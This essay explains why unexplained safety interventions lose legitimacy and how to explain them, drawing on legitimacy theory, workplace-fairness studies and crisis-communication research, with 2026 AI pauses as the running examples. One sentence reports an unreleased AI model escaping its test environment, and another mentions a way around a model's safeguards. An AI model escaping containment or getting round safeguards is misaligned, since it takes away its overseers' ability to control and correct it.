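# Why unexplained safety interventions lose legitimacy, and how to explain them

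## What is a safety intervention, and what makes one legitimate?

A safety intervention is an abrupt action that stops, withdraws or restricts something, or removes someone, to prevent harm. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend). He said no specific incident had prompted the delay, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The department pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

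Safety interventions come in four main kinds. A developer pauses an AI model. A manufacturer recalls a product, such as a food that may carry listeria. An agency issues an emergency order, a binding command that takes effect before the usual notice and hearing; the US Federal Aviation Administration used one in March 2019 to ground two Boeing 737 MAX models. A board removes a leader, as OpenAI's directors did with Sam Altman in November 2023, though people disputed how much safety motivated that decision. In each case somebody decides quickly, often on partial evidence, and other people bear much of the burden.

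Some stops need no explanation. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, starts with the red button beside an escalator. Anyone can recognise the hazard and anyone may press the button, and a rider who stumbles when the steps halt can look down and see why. In AI, the evidence is usually in a developer's test logs or an agency's files, so outsiders depend on whoever acted to tell them what it is.

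### What can be paused in AI, and who can pause it

"Pausing a model" can mean holding back a training run (the long computation that produces the model), holding back the release of a finished model, or withdrawing public access to a model that people already use. A late training run mainly hurts the developer and its investors, while a withdrawal affects customers the same day.

Readers of the news could easily have confused these in November. Ortutay described a delay in training, while on the same day Eadicicco, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), described a pause on the general release of new advanced models. Users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, might reasonably have wondered whether their own service was at risk. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, explained that the delay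 concerned an unreleased generation and left the current models available.

Almost no one but the developer can stop a training run. OpenAI paused its own frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The developer also decides whether to release a model, though governments pressure it. OpenAI held back GPT 5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request and under protest, and Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. Governments are most likely to want their own power over public access, but little law provides it. According to Perez, no AI-specific instrument in the United States gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation, and the June order was an export-control measure. The EU's AI Act requires organisations using a high-risk system to suspend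 it when they have reason to think it dangerous, but leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when use may resume.

Perez also tried to measure how often anybody stops a harmful system. He had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of them, nobody stopped the system. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, somebody usually had the means to step in but no clear authority to do so, while in cases involving vehicles and robots the means were mostly missing. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates the failure rate, since a system stopped early enough causes no incident to record.

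### What legitimacy means

An action is legitimate when the people it affects believe that the actor had the right to take it and acted properly, and so accept it even when it leaves them worse off. This idea draws on research about organisations and research about obedience to law.

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), the standard account for organisations, distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when shoppers accept a recall because they do not want to be poisoned. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, as when they think it is right to pull a dangerous product, whoever gains by it. Cognitive legitimacy rests on an action being easy to understand, or so familiar that nobody thinks to question it. Few passengers, for example, ask why their aircraft must wait for de-icing. Shoppers have had decades to get used to recalls, but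 the sudden withdrawal of an AI model is new, so whoever orders it can rely very little on familiarity.

Suchman's 1995 definition of legitimacy included the word "desirable". *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, left it out because people can find an organisation appropriate without liking it. The revised definition suits safety interventions, which few people enjoy. The review also separates organisations that people accept without thinking from those that people have examined and found proper, and treats unthinking acceptance as more secure. In a model that the review takes from the management scholar Leigh Plunkett Tost, people form a judgment of legitimacy and rely on it passively until a shock sets off a deliberate reassessment. A safety intervention is such a shock, and it leads customers and employees who had never thought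 about a company's authority to examine it and look for what justifies it.

The psychologist Tom Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, defined legitimacy as a property of an authority that leads people to believe it is "appropriate, proper, and just". People who believe this defer to the authority's decisions because they feel obliged to, rather than from fear or hope of reward. Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* found that people obey mostly because they believe in respecting legitimate authority, so lawmakers gain more by deserving respect than by threatening punishment. This work concerns police, judges and legal rules, whose right to command is old and well known. A company that switches off a service has no comparable standing, so applying Tyler's work to companies is an inference, though a reasonable one.

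Eyal and Fu (2025), in *The Work of Legitimacy*, object that Tyler's account is circular. It says people find a system legitimate because they find it fair, and those two judgments are nearly the same. They also revive the sociologist Max Weber's warning that people submit for many reasons, including self-interest, weakness and the lack of any acceptable alternative. With AI, for example, users comply with a model's withdrawal because they can no longer use it, so their compliance is no evidence that they accept the decision. It can also be a mistake to infer behavior from judgments of legitimacy. *From Judgment to Action* (2026) notes that most research has simply assumed that people act on those judgments.

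Eyal and Fu propose judging legitimacy by defensibility instead of belief. A claim to legitimacy is strong if it still stands after critics have tested it. On this view, besides reassuring people, a stated reason gives critics something to test, which a bare command does not.

Reasons can't make an intervention legitimate, though, if whoever intervenes lacks the right to act, which is the other half of the definition. In September 2026 Amodei published a first essay that argued at length for slowing AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he objected to Amodei proposing to set the pace while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and more explanation would not have answered that objection.

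### Three questions that people run together

The legal scholar Richard Fallon (2005), in *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, separated the legal, moral and sociological senses of "legitimacy" used in constitutional debates. The same division works for safety interventions. An intervention is legally legitimate if the law, or the organisation's own rules, allowed it, morally legitimate if it was right given what the actor knew, and sociologically legitimate if the people who bore its burdens accepted it.

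An intervention can be authorized, correct or accepted without being all three. A regulator could lawfully ground a safe aircraft and win wide approval. An engineer could be right to shut down a plant without authority. A board can have full formal power to dismiss a chief executive and still have the staff reject the decision, as happened at OpenAI. Legitimacy in Suchman's and Tyler's sense concerns only whether people accept the intervention.

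Confusing whether an intervention was justified with whether it was explained leads to bad arguments on both sides. People who resent an unexplained suspension call it baseless, even though there may be a sound reason that nobody has published. Officials who are sure they were right mistake a complaint about the explanation for an attack on the decision, and defend the decision instead of explaining it.

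A harder question is whether an actor should let the likelihood of public acceptance influence the decision itself. *Considering Legitimacy* (Metzger, 2020) argues that the US Supreme Court may sometimes properly take its public standing into account. This argument applies poorly to deciding whether to stop something dangerous, because an unpopular remedy does not make the hazard any smaller, but it applies well to deciding how to explain the stop.

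### What counts as a reason

"We have suspended the service for safety reasons" is an announcement. Delete the last three words and a reader knows almost as much as before. A reason is a stated ground for the action, and a full one has four parts:

- the finding: what the actor discovered, and how;
- the rule or threshold: the standard that the finding met or broke, ideally one that existed beforehand;
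- the choice of remedy: why this action, at this scale, rather than a milder or a harsher one;
- the lifting condition: the stated fact or test that would end the intervention.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's paragraph on the training delay, which covers much of this in four sentences. The finding is that Anthropic's alignment and security fell short of what it wanted for its next generation of models, and the rule is a higher standard that the company had recently set itself. The remedy, a six-week delay, fits the finding because it gives engineers time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei also ruled out a hidden incident, which readers would otherwise have assumed was the cause. In *We Must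 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained why he chose a delay over a halt, calling an end to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

The condition for lifting the intervention is the weak part. The paragraph contains a date, January, and the words "at least", but it doesn't define Anthropic's new standard or give outsiders a way to tell whether the company has met it. The law has the same gap. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

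A reason can also be the wrong type for its purpose. In *The Mark of Responsibility*, the legal philosopher John Gardner distinguishes justifications from excuses. Someone who justifies an action claims that there were adequate reasons for it, that conflicting reasons did not defeat them, and that they acted on those reasons. Someone who excuses an action concedes that adequate reasons were lacking and explains the lapse in some other way. "It was right" is a justification. "We had no choice" is usually an excuse, meaning that someone else forced the action, but it can also mean that every alternative was worse, which is a justification. A company that pulls a product only because a regulator ordered it to, and thinks the order mistaken, should make clear which of these it means, so that its customers know whose decision to question.

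Gardner's condition that one must have acted on the reasons also excludes reasons found after the decision. A good argument for a suspension that somebody first thought of a week later may prove that the suspension was right, but it does not justify the people who ordered it, because it played no part in their decision. So when an organisation changes its stated reason, observers may fairly ask which one it acted on.

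### Power to compel and dependence on cooperation

An aviation regulator can ground a fleet against the wishes of every airline because courts and penalties back its order. A company's board can dismiss an executive, but it cannot make the engineers come to work the next morning. A developer can switch off its own model but cannot stop customers from moving to a rival's. An unexplained decision may therefore survive when the actor behind it can compel compliance, but it may be undone when it depends on staff, customers or partners accepting it.

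Deephouse and colleagues write that most people will deal only with organisations they regard as legitimate. Many people who buy state lottery tickets would never bet with a bookmaker, even at much better odds. Organisations whose legitimacy is disputed also lose freedom to act, because others watch them more closely.

Tyler argues that authorities find it hard to influence people through power alone, and that willing acquiescence helps them most in times of scarcity, crisis and conflict. Safety interventions tend to happen at such times. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, add that regulating by threat can weaken people's own commitment to the rules. This matters particularly for safety regulators, who learn of many faults only because firms and their employees report them.

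Even a ruler with full legal power depends on other people. Eyal and Fu draw on the sociologist Iván Szelényi, who read Weber as more concerned with what the staff believe than with what the masses believe, because the staff carry out the commands. In a company, the staff cut off access, answer customers and explain the decision to their friends.

### Who has to be convinced

A single statement rarely serves every audience. Deephouse and colleagues describe a study of companies accused of using sweatshop labour. Investors and the general public reacted differently to the same kinds of response, and highly defensive responses slowed the companies' recovery with the public. The table lists what each audience can withhold and what it needs to know.

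| Audience | What it can withhold | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Their work, and their help in carrying out the decision | Who decided and on what finding; which work stops; what they may tell others |
| Users and customers | Their custom | Exactly what is unavailable; whether past use put them at risk; what to use meanwhile; when it will return |
| Regulators | Permission, or patience | The evidence itself; the rule that applies; whether other firms have the same problem |
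| Investors | Capital | The likely cost and length; whether an undisclosed incident lies behind the action |
| The public | Trust and political support | What harm was possible and to whom; who decided; who checks the decision |

Some critics doubt the organisation's competence, some doubt its values, and some do not understand what it did. Deephouse and colleagues match a different reassurance to each: evidence that the organisation can do its job, evidence of good character, or an explanation that makes the action understandable. A technical report that demonstrates competence will not satisfy someone who suspects a commercial motive.

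Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, eleven days before its announcement, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Amodei's assurance that no incident had caused the delay therefore mattered to shareholders as much as to people worried about the model. The delay affected staff more directly, because the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects that included alignment, Rojas reported.

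## Why do people reject actions they are given no reasons for?

Unexplained actions lose support for at least four reasons. People take the silence as disrespect, they suspect a hidden motive, they have nothing to check or contest, and they can't tell what the actor will do next. Researchers have tested the effect of disrespect most thoroughly, mainly in workplaces. The argument about predictability comes from legal theory, and few experiments have tested it.

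### How silence costs support

Psychologists who study fairness at work distinguish four kinds, which concern what employees receive, the procedure that decided it, how courteously managers treat them and the explanation they get. Informational fairness, the last of these, is how far people feel they received a truthful, specific and timely account of a decision. A 2001 questionnaire by the psychologist Jason Colquitt measures it by asking whether the decision-maker was candid, explained the procedure thoroughly and passed on the details in good time. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) pooled 183 studies and found that the four kinds tend to go together, but that each adds something to people's overall judgment of fairness. Generous compensation therefore probably doesn't fully make up for a missing explanation. Explaining takes time and exposes the speaker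 to questions, so people treat it as a sign that they matter.

People who are given no reason for an action usually guess one, based on what they already think of the actor. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019) argue in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* that citizens who know nothing about a decision judge the agency by stereotypes of government, such as waste and inefficiency. They gave 1,546 Dutch adults varying amounts of information about a regulator's choice between punishing a rule-breaker and showing leniency. Reading about the decision, rather than only a general description of the agency, increased trust in the education and health inspectorates but not in the financial markets authority. The increase fits the theory, though people may simply have liked learning that the agency does something. When a company gives no reason, people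 are more likely to suspect a financial motive or a concealed accident.

People also need a reason before they can test a decision, as Eyal and Fu's standard of defensibility requires. If a manufacturer says that a battery overheats above 40 degrees, customers can ask for the results, engineers elsewhere can try to reproduce them, and a court can ask whether the safety rule covers the case. Cohen (2010), in *The Rule of Law as the Rule of Reasons*, argues that legal thinkers now treat the rule of law as inseparable from the idea that officials justify their decisions. Having to justify a decision may also improve it. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe written reasons as a constraint on judges, who should think harder and keep closer to the law when they know others will read their reasoning. They also note that courts give few or no reasons for many decisions.

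Being able to check does not necessarily make people more trusting, though. *Latent transparency and trust in government* reports two survey experiments that told American adults about their legal rights to government records. The information left their trust in agencies unchanged or slightly lower. A general right to look up information may do less for trust than being given a reason. People may also value the chance to contest a decision without trusting the decision-maker any more.

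An actor that gives no reason for a decision also makes no commitment about how it will decide similar cases. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that stating a reason commits the speaker, at least provisionally, to decide the same way wherever the reason applies, and a reason is nearly always broader than the case at hand. If a developer withdraws an AI model because it helped testers design a toxin, that reason covers every model that does the same, including the developer's best-selling one. Other people can then predict the next decision, prepare for it, and complain if the actor breaks the pattern. Rules work the same way because they cover a class of events, while a command concerns only one, as Schauer (2009) explains in *Thinking like a lawyer*. An unexplained suspension is only a command, so a business that relies on the product cannot estimate the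 chance of another.

Schauer accepted that, because of this commitment, decision-makers may have good grounds for saying little when they can't foresee later cases, as often happens in emergencies. Most people accept it when courts enforce statutes that the legislature never explained, presumably because voters chose the legislators and can remove them. Company boards and agency officials have no such mandate from the people their decisions burden, so they depend more on being able to justify those decisions.

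### The pay cut at three factories

The best-known field evidence on explanation comes from Greenberg (1990), *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, which studied three factories in the American Midwest owned by one manufacturer. After losing two large contracts, the company cut everyone's pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of the plants instead of laying people off. Greenberg, whom the company had asked to help measure the effects, randomly assigned one of these plants to receive a full explanation and the other a poor one. The third plant, which the lost contracts did not affect, kept its normal pay and served as a comparison.

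At Plant A the company president held a meeting of about 90 minutes. He said that the cut would prevent layoffs, that it applied to everyone including him, and that managers had considered every other option. He showed charts of the cash shortfall, explained why it was temporary, and spent about an hour on questions, apologizing repeatedly. At Plant B a vice president held a meeting of about 15 minutes. He mentioned the lost contracts and the ten-week limit, gave no figures or apology, and said he could take "one or two questions" before he had to catch a plane.

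Greenberg measured theft as the percentage of stock, such as tools and supplies, that went missing each week without a known cause like waste, sales or normal use. The people who counted the stock did not know his hypothesis. The study covered the ten weeks before the pay cut, the ten weeks during it and the ten weeks after. Employees also answered questions about how fairly the company paid them, on a scale from 20 to 90.

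| | Plant A: full explanation | Plant B: poor explanation | Plant C: no pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at the start | 64 | 53 | 66 |
| Stock missing during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Fair-pay score before the cut | 61 | 57 | 61 |
| Fair-pay score during the cut | 60 | 40 | 61 |
| Fair-pay score after the cut | 56 | 57 | 58 |

Theft rates at the three plants did not differ significantly before or after the cut, and Plant C's rate stayed much the same throughout. During the cut, Plant B lost 5.2 percentage points more of its stock than Plant C, and Plant A lost 2.0 points more. If the explanations caused the difference between Plants A and B, the better one, given at Plant A, prevented about three fifths of the extra theft seen at Plant B. Nearly a quarter of Plant B's remaining workers resigned during the ten-week cut.

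Workers at Plant A did not report feeling less fairly paid during the cut, yet they stole more than workers at Plant C. Questionnaires can therefore miss some of the resistance a decision causes, which is a reason for caution about the many later studies that rely on them.

The vice president did give a reason, so the study compares a partial explanation with a fuller one, not with silence. Of the four parts of a full reason, he gave the finding (the lost contracts) and said when the cut would end. He did not say why managers had chosen a pay cut over other remedies, which the president explained at length. Both groups of workers lost the same share of their pay, so the better explanation made the cut more acceptable without making it more justified. A persuasive president might have won similar acceptance for a worse decision.

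Greenberg acknowledged that the design was weak. Each condition had only one plant, so any other difference between the plants, such as a more tolerant attitude to stealing at Plant B or less faith there that the cut would end, could have produced the same result. His significance tests treat each week's figure as a separate observation, so they are evidence that the gap persisted for ten weeks at these plants, but not that it would appear at others. He had no weekly theft figures from earlier years, so he could not rule out a seasonal rise. The president also gave more information, showed more sympathy, held a higher rank and took more questions, so nobody can tell which of these caused the gap.

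Greenberg ran a laboratory experiment in 1993 that avoids the problem of comparing whole factories. He paid students for a task and explained the rate of pay either curtly or at length. Students who heard the curt explanation were more likely to take more money than he had told them they deserved, according to a summary on the teaching site 1Cademy, *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*. This makes it more likely that the explanations mattered at the factories too, although taking a few extra dollars from an experimenter is a much smaller act than stealing from an employer.

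### What the pooled studies found

*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) is a meta-analysis that pooled 54 independent samples from earlier research to examine the effects of giving an explanation and of its adequacy. Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was, and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Adequate explanations had a moderate to strong association with less retaliation, so Greenberg's result was not limited to his three factories.

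Explanations helped more when the outcome was bad for the people affected, and when it involved their material interests, relationships or moral beliefs. A safety intervention usually meets at least one of these conditions. People lose money or a service they rely on, and the intervention often implies that somebody behaved dangerously.

In this research an excuse means pointing to something outside the decision-maker's control, and excuses worked better than justifications. Fairness theory, from the psychologists Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano, offers an explanation for why both help. In this theory, people blame a decision-maker when they believe that they would have been better off otherwise and that the decision-maker could and should have acted differently. An excuse disputes the belief that it could have acted differently, and a justification disputes the belief that it should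 have. Greenberg's president used both, arguing that the lost contracts made savings necessary and that a pay cut was kinder than layoffs.

Not everyone who stops something should claim to have had no choice. A developer that delays its own model, or a board that dismisses its own chief executive, has chosen to act, and that excuse would misrepresent the decision. An excuse also aims to reduce blame rather than persuade people that the action was proper. It may calm customers but still leave them thinking that nobody should have stopped the product.

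The meta-analysis may overstate the effect of adequate explanations where researchers measured adequacy by asking the people affected, because someone who already trusts a manager is more likely to find the manager's explanation adequate. In a review of explanations at work, Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggested that some of the variation comes from the people who receive the explanation, which would limit what better wording can do for an audience that is already hostile.

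### Whether an empty reason is enough

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports a famous experiment that seems to show that the content of a reason hardly matters. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table gives the percentage who agreed.

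| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people habitually agree to requests that come with anything that sounds like a reason, until the request is large enough to make them think about it. Losing a product one depends on is a large burden, so, based on these figures, adding "for safety reasons" to the announcement of a suspension should not make people more likely to accept it.

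The figures are too uncertain to support much, however. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) calculates that the empty reason had an advantage of 33 percentage points for small favours, with a standard error of 14. With small and large favours combined, the advantage falls to 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, so it could easily be zero. For large favours, the advantage of the real reason was also not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Gelman also describes how a business book, a news story and an article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman repeated the result for small favours as if it held for all requests.

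Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more experiments at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. The two that compared her new requests with Langer's did not reproduce the original result. People agreed less often when the reason was within the speaker's control ("I don't want to wait") than when it was not ("I feel really sick"), so they were evidently listening to the content. Their preference for the reason the speaker couldn't help resembles the advantage of excuses in the meta-analysis. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one that made the study famous.

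### Why openness sometimes fails

Political scientists who tested whether openness makes people accept government decisions found much weaker effects than the workplace researchers did, and sometimes harmful ones. Much of the difference comes from whether the studies showed people the reasons for a decision or the discussion that led to it.

de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, tested this with invented decisions at a school. People were more willing to accept the procedure when they could see the reasoning, and it was enough for the decision-makers to explain themselves carefully after meeting behind closed doors. Letting people watch the whole process improved on this only when the participants argued respectfully and rationally. In a related experiment about new rules of conduct at a school, giving the reasons increased acceptance of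 the decision and giving an account of the deliberations did not.

Grimmelikhuijsen (2010), in *Transparency of public decision-making*, found that people who could read full information about how a local government reached its decisions thought it less competent. He suggests that they had expected a rational process and found a chaotic one. An organisation that publishes the minutes of a frantic night of emergency meetings could also seem less competent, even if its decision was right.

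Some reasons also offend people. de Fine Licht's doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, reports five scenario experiments, several of them about rationing healthcare, in which openness could reduce legitimacy when decisions concerned life and death. A further paper on these experiments, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht, 2014), links this to trade-offs that many people regard as forbidden, such as weighing a life against money. When officials explain that they made such a trade-off, the explanation itself angers people. The thesis also found that giving people mainly the justification for a decision can work as well as more demanding kinds of openness, or better.

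People also judge openness by its reputation. *Transparency actually* (de Fine Licht, 2014) reports an experiment with 1,099 participants, in which those who thought a decision-making process was transparent considered it fairer and accepted the decision more readily. But their impression depended mostly on cues, such as what outside sources said about the process. How open the process really was had no direct effect on acceptance. Publishing evidence may therefore not be enough to win acceptance, and an organisation could win it by appearing open while disclosing very little.

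People's prior views of government also matter. In *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and three similar ones in South Korea. Transparency had little effect on trust in either country and sometimes lowered it. The negative effect was much stronger in South Korea, which the researchers attribute to national values, including how readily people accept unequal power. An explanation that reassures people in one country may therefore unsettle people in another, which is a problem for a company that withdraws a product worldwide with a single statement.

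The effect of openness also depends on how much people know. Esade's *Transparency and Trust in Government* reports that in an online experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen and Albert Meijer, openness had no effect on people who knew a lot about government. People who knew little about government and were inclined to distrust it thought it less competent when openness was low. Most people know little about how AI developers test their models, so if the pattern carries over, failing to explain a suspension would do the most harm among users who already distrust the company.

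These experiments mostly measured trust in an institution or approval of its procedure, whereas the workplace studies measured how people reacted to a decision that hurt them. The results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. People can accept a recall without trusting the manufacturer any more than before, and getting them to stop using the product depends on their acceptance.

### How far the results carry over to emergencies

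Research provides good evidence that a full and considerate explanation reduces resistance to an unwelcome decision more than a perfunctory one does, but weaker evidence that the reasons would do so without the sympathy. Researchers have done the least field testing on giving no explanation at all, because few employers would agree to cut pay without explanation for a study.

These settings differ from an emergency. The company president in Greenberg's study knew why money was short, when the shortage would end and what the alternatives were, and he had charts ready. Officials who ground an aircraft on the day of a crash may not know what caused it, how long the grounding will last or what else they could do. Participants in the scenario experiments read one finished explanation and had no reason to think it would change. In an emergency, the first account is often incomplete and occasionally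 wrong, and journalists, competitors or the person who has just lost a job give different versions. These experiments did not test whether to give a partial explanation immediately or wait.

The effect of higher stakes is also uncertain. Explanations mattered more after bad outcomes in the meta-analysis, and a real reason seemed to matter more for the large favour at the copying machine, so reasons should matter more in an emergency. The healthcare experiments suggest the opposite for decisions about life and death. But officials who ration treatment must explain why someone will go without it, while a company that recalls food because it may carry listeria is putting safety before money, which few people find offensive.

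The awkward trade-offs appear when the actor explains why it did not go further, such as why it recalled one batch instead of all of them, waited two days for a second test, or will restart a service with some danger remaining. Candour is most likely to reduce support here, but omitting these explanations also has a drawback, since the vice president at Plant B likewise failed to explain the choice of remedy.

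## Does it matter more to be early or to be complete?

In an emergency, whoever orders a stop often has to choose between explaining it immediately and explaining it fully. Researchers in crisis communication, the study of how organisations address the public when something has gone wrong, have tested whether speaking first helps and how much detail an early statement needs. Their results apply only partly here, because they mostly study organisations that admit a fault rather than ones that stop something.

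### How an information vacuum fills

An information vacuum begins when people learn of an action and lasts until whoever took it explains it. A company may be able to keep a chemical leak secret for weeks, but it cannot hide the closure of a service that thousands of people use every day.

People then look for a cause. Psychologists find that they search hardest when an event is both unpleasant and unexpected, as a sudden suspension usually is. In *Dealing with external stakeholders during the crisis*, the communication scholar Augustine Pang describes how people turn to the media for answers, and the media demand immediate ones from the organisation.

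The first coherent account of a crisis tends to take hold, even if it comes from a rival or former employee who knows little. A story with a culprit and a motive is easier to repeat than "we don't know yet". Most people learn about a crisis from the news and adopt the interpretation they find there, and an organisation can establish its own version much more easily before the coverage settles on one.

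Once a wrong account has spread, the organisation has to displace it. *Countering Corporate Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies with 5,650 participants, found that organisations' responses reduced belief in false claims by 0.24 standard deviations, so the average person who saw a response believed the claim less strongly than about 59 per cent of those who did not. The responses raised belief in the organisation's own account by 0.44 standard deviations, so some people apparently accept the correction while still partly believing the false claim. *Explicating the information vacuum* (Woon and Pang, 2017) describes how an information vacuum can persist and deepen before it resolves.

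### Who gets the blame

The communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory, the most widely studied theory in the field. In this theory, a crisis damages an organisation's reputation to the extent that people hold the organisation responsible. People who blame it also become angry, and may stop buying from it or complain to others. Coombs therefore recommends choosing a response according to how much blame the type of crisis attracts.

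| Type of crisis | Examples | Blame | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation is a victim | Natural disaster, product tampering, false rumour | Very little | Information and concern; denial if the rumour is false |
| Accident | Equipment failure, technical fault in a product | Little | An excuse or a justification |
| Preventable harm | Human error, misconduct | A great deal | Compensation, a full apology |

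An organisation that has had similar crises before, or has treated people badly, should respond as if its crisis were one row lower in the table. For every type of crisis, Coombs says the organisation should first tell people how to protect themselves, then help them cope by explaining what happened and what it is doing about it, and by expressing concern for those harmed. It should address its reputation last.

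In Coombs's experiments, a full apology for an accident protected reputation no better than an excuse accompanied by basic information. An excessive response can also make people think the crisis is worse than they thought. A company that pauses a product purely as a precaution runs that risk if it apologises as though it had hurt someone.

Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies of the theory. Reputation had a correlation of -0.54 with blame, which is strong for this type of research, but only 0.23 with response strategies. Squaring these figures shows that blame is associated with about 29 per cent of the variation in reputation, and the response with about 5 per cent. What people think the organisation did therefore seems to matter much more than what it says afterwards,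 although people who already dislike an organisation may also be quicker to blame it. The results also depended on which invented crisis the researchers used and whom they recruited. In *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, Coombs accepted that the findings help show where his theory works and where other approaches are better.

The theory fits safety interventions awkwardly because people can object to either the hazard or the intervention. A regulator that grounds an aircraft did not cause the fault, but airlines and passengers may still be furious with it for the grounding, and no row of the table covers that case. A developer that pauses its own model has to answer for both the hazard and the pause, and apologizing for letting the hazard arise does not explain why a pause was the right remedy.

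### Experiments on speaking first

When an organisation announces its own problem before anyone else does, researchers call it "stealing thunder", a phrase from the courtroom, where defence lawyers often raise the weak points of their own case before the prosecutor can. *Stealing thunder* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes the first tests of the tactic, from 1993, in which participants reviewed versions of a criminal trial. Participants thought a defendant less guilty and more credible when he had revealed damaging information himself.

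There are two main explanations. People may treat information as more important when someone seems to have been keeping it from them, so a voluntary admission makes the news seem more ordinary. They also tend to trust a speaker who says something against their own interest.

Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen tested the idea on organisations in 2005 and found that people judged a crisis to be less severe when the organisation revealed it, according to a literature review in Alriyami (2020), *Steal Thunder or Be Trumped Up*. Alriyami then ran a larger experiment in which 940 Americans read a tweet about an invented crisis at a real company (Dow, Cadillac, Nestlé or Southwest Airlines). The tweet came from either the company or the *New York Times*. Participants who heard from the company found it more credible and were more willing to buy from it.

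Claeys and Cauberghe (2012), in *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin*, asked whether an organisation that speaks first also needs to apologise. They divided 137 participants into four groups, varying whether the organisation spoke first and whether it gave only objective information or added a response designed to restore its reputation, such as an apology. The organisation did better with the added response when someone else had broken the news, but plain information was enough when it had spoken first.

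This result is the most useful one for someone who must speak before settling who was at fault, since it implies that an early factual statement can be enough on its own for a while. But with only about 34 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from apologising. The result also does not mean that an organisation that has injured people owes them no apology.

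Speaking first helps some organisations more than others. In *Should the shady steal thunder?*, Beldad, Laar and Hegner (2018) gave 273 Dutch participants scenarios that varied who spoke first, whether the organisation's reputation was good or bad, and whether the crisis involved a harmful product or immoral conduct. After disclosing early, organisations with a good reputation were trusted more than those with a bad one. Speaking first worked better than waiting when a product had caused harm. This second result is more encouraging for safety interventions, since most of them concern hazards rather than scandals.

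### Early but vague

An early statement that says very little may be almost useless. In four studies, Nguyen and colleagues compared confessions at different levels of detail with the same news coming from someone else. Highly specific confessions protected both the speaker's reputation for honesty and people's overall opinion of him. General and moderately specific ones gave at best weak protection to his reputation for honesty and none to people's overall opinion. One of their examples of a general confession is George W. Bush's admission of past problems with drinking, which he presumably hoped would soften later reports of a drink-driving conviction.

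"We have suspended the service for safety reasons" is a general confession too, and it leaves the interesting details for someone else to reveal.

Organisations often stay vague because they don't yet know the details, but in the meantime they can explain why they are coming forward or how they found the problem. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) tested both explanations. In its main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted a donation from a prohibited source, then rated his trustworthiness from 1 to 9. He scored 3.8 when an oversight committee revealed the donation and 4.8 when he revealed it himself. The score rose to 5.6 if he also explained why he was coming forward, and to 5.7 if he instead explained how his team had found the problem. Neither explanation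 contained substantial new facts about the offence.

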